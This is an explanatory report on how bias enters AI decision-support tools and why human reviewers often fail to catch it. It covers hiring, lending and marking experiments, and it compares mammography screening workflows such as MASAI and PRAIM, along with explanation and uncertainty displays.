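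Developers also choose the inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have nothing to do with strokes but pick out people who use a lot of healthcare, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

Some bias comes from who appears in the data, although developers decide whether the data are good enough to use. Suppose a skin-cancer program is trained on 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show dark skin. Even if it got all 200 wrong, it could still be right on 98% of the photographs. More photographs of dark skin would probably help.

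More data from the same source does not help when the labels are consistently wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023) give an example from medicine in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. If doctors regularly misdiagnose a condition when certain features are present, software that learns from their records will make the same mistake.

The developer or the organisation using the software also has to judge where to set the threshold. The choice often depends on capacity, since a care programme with 500 places needs a threshold that about 500 people reach. A threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in treatment. If a mammography program tends to give cancers in dense breast tissue a score of 12 and other cancers a score of 30, a threshold of 10 catches both kinds, while a threshold of 15 misses most of the cancers in dense tissue. A radiologist who sees only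 the areas the software marks cannot tell that it found something and scored it 12, below the threshold.

Finally, a tool may be used on a population that its developers did not build it for. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested software that rates surgeons' skills and explains its ratings. The researchers trained it at one hospital and then used it at two others. When the software rated needle handling at the first hospital, its explanations were more reliable for some surgeons than for others, depending on the size of the prostate they were operating on. The researchers found no such difference at the second hospital, and at the third the difference was reversed. A developer who tests for bias at one site therefore learns rather little about bias at the next. Here the bias comes from using a particular tool at a particular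 site, which is usually the buyer's decision.

### Why reviewers seldom notice

A doctor who checks a Black patient's low score in the care programme sees few appointments and low costs, which fit the score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the doctor may not know that such a score can reflect years of under-treatment. The evidence of bias comes from comparing Black patients with white patients who have the same score, and the patient's file doesn't include that comparison.

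Specialists are unlikely to notice an AI's biases through experience. Suppose the AI misses 20% of the diseased patients in a minority group and 10% of other diseased patients. A radiologist who reads scans from 10 diseased patients in that group each year would have, on average, one extra miss to notice, and she might never learn of it.

Specialists also tend to share the errors of software that learned from their own profession. If radiologists have learned to read a certain faint pattern as harmless, software trained on their reports learns to clear it, and the radiologist checking the software clears it too.

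In the screening example, the AI finds 90 of the 100 patients with the disease, and a specialist working alone finds 85. The table shows two ways the specialist could reach 85.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist finds, of the 90 the AI finds | 76.5 | 82 |
| Specialist finds, of the 10 the AI misses | 8.5 | 3 |
| Specialist's total | 85 | 85 |
| Both miss | 1.5 | 7 |

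The specialist's accuracy is the same in both versions, and so is the AI's, but together they miss nearly five times as many patients when they share errors.

Automation bias adds more missed patients when errors are independent than when they are shared. If it makes the specialist miss 40% of the extra patients they would otherwise catch, as in the earlier calculation, the number both miss rises by 3.4 with independent errors but only by 1.2, from 7 to 8.2, with shared ones. Even if a hospital with shared errors trained its radiologists to resist the software completely, it would recover only about one patient in 100. To find the other seven, it needs different evidence, such as another type of scan or a reader who trained in a different tradition.

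Explanations of the output may not help much either. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe mixed results from research on explanations, with some studies suggesting that they increase over-reliance. They cite, among others, Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who studied systematically biased diagnostic AI with explanations. In the health-cost case, even an accurate explanation could mislead. It would list few hospital visits and low past spending, which are sensible reasons for predicting low costs, but it would not show the doctor that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

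### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating when they knew it might. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. For the job task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the loan task, they received 100 units of experimental currency, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

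The researchers then trained models to predict who would be among the top 30% of workers or borrowers. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and grades for the characteristics it used. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

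Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had explained the difference.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion more than automation bias. But even a weak influence can lead to discrimination if it always favors the same group. If an AI always recommends the man in a pair of one man and one woman, and reviewers choose him 55% of the time, men get 55 of every 100 jobs and women get 45, so men get 22% more.

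Without AI, the professionals chose women somewhat more often than men with the same characteristics. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives the same result for the generic model in its summary, but one passage says only that the model reduced discrimination against men, and another describes a reversal among male professionals.

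The generic model led the professionals to choose fewer Italian applicants. The fair model did not change the existing nationality bias, including German professionals' preference for German applicants. The longer report is inconsistent about whether the generic model influenced Germans or Italians more.

Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred Italians chose more Italians, and this link was about equally strong with the fair model, the generic model or no AI. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that a fair AI might give prejudiced reviewers a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

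In interviews with 13 of the participants, most obstacles to correcting a biased output had little to do with the software. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. The 13 were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in AI and fairness than their colleagues.

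The task differed from real hiring in that the professionals' expertise did not help them. Working alone, they did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Following the generic model every time would have earned more, with about 120 units repaid on each loan instead of 110, but this advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. If gender did help to predict who could add up quickly, the reason to reject the generic model's advice was fairness, not accuracy. Reviewers whose pay depends on accuracy have little incentive to reject advice because it is unfair.

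### Hiring with other biased recommendations

In an experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Their choices followed the bias, as the title of HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, which makes it easier to attribute the shift to the recommendations but provides little evidence of how biased real hiring tools are.

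Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before running their own searches, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers measured the ratio of a woman's chance of selection to a man's, where 1 means equal chances.

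| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if it contacted its own top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The ratio among the people recruiters contacted was 0.79 when they chose from the AI's list and 0.88, the highest in the study, in the searches they ran afterwards. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations somehow improved the later searches.

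That explanation is uncertain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard a job seemed or its industry. Where they used it, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. This comparison is stronger evidence because both ratios come from the same vacancies, so the choice of vacancies cannot explain the difference.

The ratio is a rough measure of fairness, though, because it compares the people selected with everyone in the database, not with everyone qualified for the job. A vacancy in a trade with few women will look biased even if the recruiter chooses impartially. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

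Jobindex had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters since 2021, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment in Italy and Germany saw every applicant's gender and nationality. This difference may be important. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned its bias from the earlier period, when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the recruiters were correcting a bias that came from recruiters' earlier behaviour.

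The Danish recruiters did not correct all of the bias. Women were under-represented among the people contacted in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Even in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, recruiters contacted men disproportionately often. The Danish recruiters and the professionals using the fair model had biases of their own, so a reviewer cannot serve as a neutral standard for correcting an AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fairer AI reduced a gender bias that the reviewers had shown without it.

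### Harsh scores and lenient scores

Reviewers may correct bias more readily in one direction than the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to re-mark student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI had.

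When the score of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by about 1.4 points if the score came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference.

So if marking software is too harsh on one group of pupils, teachers may let more of the error stand than they would if a colleague had made it. Teachers in the experiment were even less accurate when the score was too generous, missing the fair mark by 1.8 to 1.9 points whether the score supposedly came from software or a colleague. Each teacher marked only one script, and the experiment did not compare groups of pupils, so it shows how a harsh error survives review but not whether reviewers would notice a pattern of such errors.

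### When accepted outputs become the next labels

Organisations often record reviewers' decisions as the correct answers for past cases, and developers train the next version of the software on them. If reviewers accepted biased outputs, the training data now contains that bias, where it looks like specialist judgment.

The screening example shows how completely this can hide an error. In the version with shared errors, the AI finds 90 of the 100 patients, the specialist adds three, and both miss seven. If the programme records people as diseased only when the AI or the specialist finds the disease, its records will list 93 patients and count the other seven as healthy. Measured against these records, the AI finds 97% of patients, the specialist finds 91%, and the two together find 100%. The next version of the software learns from seven diseased scans labelled "healthy", and tests against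 the same records will count it as correct when it calls those scans healthy.

Screening has a partial remedy, because people with an undetected disease often fall ill and return. A hospital that links old scans to later diagnoses can correct the seven labels. Employers and lenders usually can't do this, because they don't see how the people they turned down would have done. Jobindex trained its software on candidates' replies to recruiters, so the training data had no replies from candidates whom no recruiter had contacted. The company did not retrain the model during the 27-month study, so the data do not show whether the bias would have grown.

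Bias can also return through the reviewers. In three experiments in 2023, Vicente and Matute asked people to decide whether invented tissue samples showed an invented disease. Participants only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light, where it was always wrong.

In the second experiment, which had 199 online participants, those with the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for the others. The people who had used the AI also leaned towards its error on new samples that were exactly half dark and half light, for which it had never given advice.

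In the third experiment, half of the 197 participants worked with the AI first and then without it, and the other half did the reverse. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong with it and 33% wrong afterwards without it. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, but despite this practice their error rate rose to 37% with the AI. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

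Counting coloured dots for a few minutes is very different from practising medicine, and these students and online volunteers lacked a pathologist's years of training. However, Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports a similar effect in experiments with 1,401 people. Interacting with biased AI amplified participants' own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did.

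Specialists who have used the software for years may repeat its errors even when they label cases without it, so switching it off for a month may not be enough to get clean labels. Labels from specialists who have never used the software, or from a later test result, are safer.

Warnings reduce the problem but do not remove it. In their 2026 follow-up experiments, Vicente and Matute found that people acquired less of the bias when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it and then used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

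### Checks for developers and auditors

A reviewer can report a suspicious case, but most of the checks that expose inherited bias require comparing groups across many cases. Developers, the organisation that uses the software and auditors are responsible for those checks.

| Point of entry | Where the bias comes from | Check | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Developer's judgment | Compare it with a more direct measure of what matters, for each group | Developer, then auditor |
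| People in the data | Property of the data | Count cases in each group and test accuracy separately | Developer |
| Labels | Property of the data | Relabel a sample using later results or outside specialists | Developer and auditor |
| Threshold | Judgment of the developer or user organisation | See who falls just below it | User organisation and auditor |
| Population | Mismatch between tool and place | Repeat the tests on local cases | User organisation and auditor |

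The check on the outcome should come first, since a mistake there makes the later accuracy figures misleading. It can also require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible outcomes before a developer commits to one. The researchers tested the method on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that samples of this size were enough to identify the outcome with the least bias.

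Leaving out sensitive inputs is a more common precaution, but it can make a model less accurate and doesn't always work. When the Joint Research Centre's team removed gender and nationality from the lending model, its measured accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. The team had first tried software for reducing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Other inputs can also stand in for the missing ones. Income, for instance, may carry a good deal of information about gender.

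Auditors, unlike the model, need the sensitive information. When Jobindex hid gender from its recruiters, it also stopped asking new job seekers for it. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many people's gender from their first names. This worked well, but would be much less reliable for something like disability. An organisation can avoid having to infer the information by collecting it and storing it where auditors can see it but reviewers cannot.

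Auditors also have to choose what to compare. Equal selection rates may be a reasonable aim for equally qualified job applicants, but if one group of patients is sicker, a fair care programme should select a larger share of that group. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that standard fairness measures need to be used carefully in medicine because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ.

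An audit of the software alone would miss bias in the decisions people make with it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, such an audit would have passed the fair model, even though German professionals using it still preferred German applicants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, recommends continuously monitoring AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An auditor who has both the AI's outputs and the final decisions can compare groups at each stage. If a gap appears in the outputs, the developer has to look for the cause in the outcome, the data or the threshold. If it appears only in the decisions, the organisation has to look at its reviewers and the guidelines they follow.

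## Choosing when and how the specialist sees the AI output

An audit can find wrong decisions only after reviewers have made them. An organisation can also influence decisions beforehand through its workflow, by choosing which cases a specialist reads, whether the AI output is on the screen while they read, and who settles disagreements. Two hospitals with the same software and equally good radiologists can miss diagnoses in different patients because they arrange the reading differently.

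### Six workflows in the screening example

In the screening example, the AI marks 585 of 10,000 scans, including those of 90 of the 100 patients with the disease. The table shows how many patients each workflow could find if the specialist accepted every correct mark and made errors independently of the AI. The specialist would then find 8.5 of the 10 patients the AI misses. Both assumptions are optimistic, so real results would probably be worse.

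| Workflow | When the specialist sees the output | Scans to read | Patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | From the start | 10,000 | 98.5 |
| Specialist first, then AI | After recording an answer | 10,000 | 98.5 |
| AI as one of two readers | Only when settling a disagreement | 10,000, plus disagreements | 98.5 |
| AI sorts, and specialists read only marked scans | From the start | 585 | 90 |
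| AI defers uncertain scans | Never, on deferred scans | 4,000 | 96.8 |
| AI alerts after an all-clear | After clearing a scan the AI marks | 10,000, plus alerts | 98.5 |

For the deferral row, suppose that the software rates 6,000 of the unmarked scans as clearly normal and passes the other 3,415 to the specialist without an opinion. Suppose also that eight of the 10 missed patients are among those 3,415.

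Four of the workflows have the same ceiling, but they differ in how easily a specialist falls short of it.

### Output before or after the specialist's own reading

With AI first, the AI's marks are already on the scan when the specialist opens it. She can reject false alarms and look for patients the AI missed, but nobody learns what she would have decided alone, and she has little reason to search hard when a scan is unmarked.

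*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports on radiologists who read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they flagged 84% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the other women. With AI support, they flagged 78% and cleared 85%. The AI alone flagged 69% and cleared 96%, so the support moved the radiologists' results closer to the AI's on both measures. Overall, the radiologists were right on 75% of the mammograms without AI and 81% with it, and the AI alone was right on 82%.

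In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The four radiologists' final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. The gap arose because the AI had raised more false alarms than the human readers. When the first readings were of equal quality, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI's marks as with a radiologist's.

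The radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, presumably because a benign mass looks more like cancer. They also rejected 13 correct marks.

If the specialist reads first, she records an answer before seeing the output and may then revise her answer. The output can still draw her attention to something she overlooked, and the organisation keeps a record of her unaided judgment. But she can also abandon a correct answer, as doctors did in the heart-sound experiment.

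Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested this order with 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Each doctor judged 20 chest X-rays, half of them showing a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), and then saw the AI's version. On the subtle cases, doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of those they chose to order a CT scan after seeing the AI's mark. The researchers used only X-rays on which the AI was correct, so they measured how often a mark leads doctors to reconsider a missed diagnosis, but not how doctors respond to a wrong mark.

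### AI as one of two readers

In many screening programmes, two people read every mammogram separately, and one or more colleagues settle disagreements (arbitration). If the AI replaces one of the readers, the remaining human reader never sees its output. Arbitration can catch a cancer that only the AI or only the human reader misses, but if both miss it, there is no disagreement and nobody reviews the mammogram again.

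Arbitrators can also reject a correct finding. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers arbitrate, following each centre's normal procedure. They counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later to see whether the AI could have found them early.

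Before arbitration, the AI or the human reader had flagged 34% of the cancers that the programme did not find until its next round. After arbitration, only 8% were still flagged. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Researchers had a recorded location for the cancer in 84 of these, and the AI had boxed only the correct spot in 24. In another 36 it had boxed the wrong place, so it was reasonable to reject its evidence even though the woman had cancer.

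The arbitrators also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. The workflow did about as well as two human readers, with half as many initial readings but 53% more arbitrations. Warren and colleagues estimate that it would cut reading time by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that detection rose by 17.7% when researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of the software. In the study with real arbitrators in London, detection barely changed, at 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6. The two studies used different data, but a simulation can easily overestimate the benefit if it doesn't account for how often people will overrule a correct AI.

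ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in a working screening programme, found that one radiologist plus AI detected slightly more cancers than two radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the totals as 261 and 250 respectively.

### Reading fewer scans

Reviewing only flagged cases saves an organisation the most work, but in the screening example it finds at most 90 of the 100 patients. Reading all 10,000 scans instead of the 585 flagged ones is about 17 times as much work and can find some of the other 10. If the specialist finds 8.5 of them on average, each one takes about 1,100 extra readings, compared with six or seven readings for each patient found among the flagged scans.

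The extra reading is worthwhile only if specialists find patients that the AI misses, and sometimes they don't. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compares several workflows on 93,319 past X-rays from small health facilities in Yichang, China. Radiologists had found 70 of the 273 tuberculosis cases. The AI alone flagged 229, including all 70 that the radiologists had found. Reading only the flagged X-rays would have cut the radiologists' work by 85.5% without losing any of those 70 cases.

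But the AI had flagged 13,515 X-rays to find those 229 cases. If the radiologists had reviewed the flagged X-rays and made the same judgments as before, they would have dismissed 159 correct flags and found the same 70 cases. This workflow gives radiologists fewer X-rays to read either way, but it finds more patients only if they accept flags on X-rays that look normal to them.

With deferral, the software gives an opinion only on scans it rates as clearly normal or highly suspicious, and specialists read the uncertain ones unaided. Its output therefore can't sway them on the scans where it is least reliable. But if nobody reads the scans rated clearly normal, specialists can't catch the errors among them, and an AI can be wrong with high confidence about a kind of tumour that was rare in its training data.

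People may also prefer this division of work. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants disliked checking every test but felt more positive about making sure borderline cases got a fair grade.

### Alerts after an all-clear

In the last workflow, the specialist reads each scan without AI marks. If she clears one that the software rates as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The output never appears when she reports a finding, so it can't lead her to drop a correct one. The alerts don't reduce her false alarms or help when both she and the AI miss a finding. She might also read less carefully once she knows the alerts are there.

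*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI alerts in PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. After further discussion among colleagues, the programme recalled 541 of these women and diagnosed 204 cancers. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

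Alerts can be much less productive. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe a Scottish study of 10,889 women in which the AI's opinion appeared only after two readers, and arbitrators where needed, had cleared the woman. Readers reviewed 1,345 alerts, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 alerts. The software had a lower threshold than in Germany, and a complete double reading had left fewer cancers to find. The alerts added 6% to the number of readings, and most of the extra readings took 30 seconds or less.

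In just over half of the cases the Scottish readers dismissed, they had looked at an earlier mammogram and found no notable change.

### The Swedish and German screening studies

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence for any of these workflows. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so MASAI combined the sorting and AI-first workflows. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

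PRAIM combined deferral with alerts, and radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal, had alerts ready for 1.5% and provided no assessment of the rest.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
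| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20 (interim results) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Not compared |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not yet reported |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds after a normal result, so they include those that screening missed. MASAI's final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the preset margin of 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers,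 82 compared with 93. The counts are correct, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But a cancer counted as missed only if it surfaced within about two years, so finding more slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if those cancers would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been found until the next screening round or later. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

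PRAIM is harder to interpret because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. Before the adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the adjustment. The research team also included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

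More than half of PRAIM's additional detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become invasive. Eisemann and colleagues used past decisions to calculate that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, the amount of reading would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

Both studies tested a whole workflow. In MASAI, the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Detection could have risen even if radiologists had accepted every output, provided the AI was good enough. To measure how well radiologists caught the AI's errors, researchers would need to look separately at the cases where it was wrong.

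PRAIM's counts hint at this. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 23 per 100,000. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans with the tag, which they read in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans without an opinion. But the numbers of cancers are small, and a radiologist who noticed something odd may have switched viewers before reporting it. The interval cancers should help settle the question.

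England began a larger trial in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting AI suggestions to online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to make a meal healthier. In the first, called cognitive forcing, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. The second delayed the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. The three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

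Specialists have benefited less. Cognitive forcing did not improve doctors' overall accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. In the Milan mammography experiment, the AI's altered categories misled radiologists almost as often when they decided before seeing the output as when they saw it from the start.

The experiments differ too much to compare directly. Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, compared cognitive forcing with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues compared it with showing the recommendation first. A plausible reason for the weaker results is that recording an answer makes a doctor examine the case, which doctors and radiologists with years of training would probably have done anyway. Recording an answer helps against the weak form of automation bias, where people don't examine the case, but much less against the strong form, where they examine it,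 reach the right answer and then defer to the AI.

The alert workflow is attractive because it uses cognitive forcing without showing the specialist a contrary opinion when she has found something. In the German programme, an alert could prompt a radiologist to add a recall but never to withdraw one. An organisation that shows the output after every answer could get some of the same protection by requiring a colleague's agreement before a specialist withdraws a finding.

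### Explanations

An explanation might list the factors behind a score or colour the part of an image that influenced it, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In Jabbour and colleagues' tests with clinicians, explanations also failed to undo the harm from biased models.

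The Milan radiologists did resist wrong categories better with heatmaps, though their familiarity with the mammograms may explain the improvement.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile such findings in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When an explanation was hard to follow, people had less reason to use it.

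Many explanations of medical images leave the hard part of checking to the specialist. A coloured patch on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the tissue is cancer. By contrast, a welfare officer can check an explanation such as "no previous claims" against a claims record in a minute. If the record shows two claims, the officer has found an error without needing to understand the model.

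Explanations could also help people accept correct output. Warren and colleagues suggest making the AI easier to interpret, because arbitrators overruled so many correct recalls. Many of those arbitrators had compared the mammogram with an earlier one, and a box around a spot doesn't show whether the software took the earlier image into account. A note that the spot had grown by three millimetres would give them something to measure, and would help them reject the mark if the spot had not grown.

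### Displays of uncertainty

A reviewer who sees only a score of 7 cannot tell whether every reasonable model would give the same score or another would give a 4. Showing a range, or a second model's score, might help reviewers decide how much weight to give the score.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) uses a field experiment at a highly selective American university to study decisions that algorithmic uncertainty could affect. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers saw an algorithmic score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, with 10 meaning the highest predicted chance of admission. The university used the score to direct officers' attention and set no cut-off. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters.

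The researchers trained two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The average difference across all applicants was 1.49 points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show officers, who didn't know which model it came from.

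Lee and colleagues call the effect of this choice algorithmic sensitivity. For the applicants on whom the models disagreed, it is

$$AS = E[Y(H) - Y(L)]$$

where *H* is the higher of the applicant's two scores, *L* is the lower, and *Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. A value of 0.10 would mean that showing the higher score raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points. The measure needs no correct answer to compare decisions with, which is useful in admissions, where people can reasonably disagree about whom to admit.

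Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could be zero. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. For example, showing the higher score was associated with an admission rate 3.7 percentage points lower when the first model's score was three points higher, but 3.7 percentage points higher when the second model's score was four points higher. The researchers also found no clear effect among applicants with a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, or in any demographic group they examined.

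Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and they rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of 0.4 percentage points would mean a tenth more admissions, and an increase of one point would mean a quarter more. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but there could still be one big enough to matter to applicants.

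The experiment also doesn't show why the effect was small. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, but that would happen even if officers never looked at it, because the models had learned from earlier officers' decisions. Because there were no correct answers to check decisions against, the experiment also can't show whether officers caught errors.

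Each officer in the experiment saw one score, with no indication of uncertainty or that another model disagreed. To test the effect of showing uncertainty, researchers could show some officers both scores and others only one, then compare how they decide. The results suggest that showing uncertainty would change little in a setting like this, where people read a whole file and treat the score as a rough guide. It might matter more where a score almost settles the outcome, as in the Spanish police system, because an officer who sees "low, possibly medium" has a reason to ask another question.

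With deferral, the software gives no output when its confidence is low, which is simpler for the specialist than having to interpret a probability. This works only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Choosing a workflow for three settings

If a screening programme for a rare disease already has two people read every scan but is short of radiologists, it has good reason to copy MASAI's workflow. That workflow is the only one here with both a randomised comparison and a full count of interval cancers. A programme with one reader per scan can't copy it as easily, because it has no second reading to cut. For that programme, the best choice seems to be for the radiologist to read each scan unaided and then see any AI alerts, with a threshold high enough to keep alerts rare.

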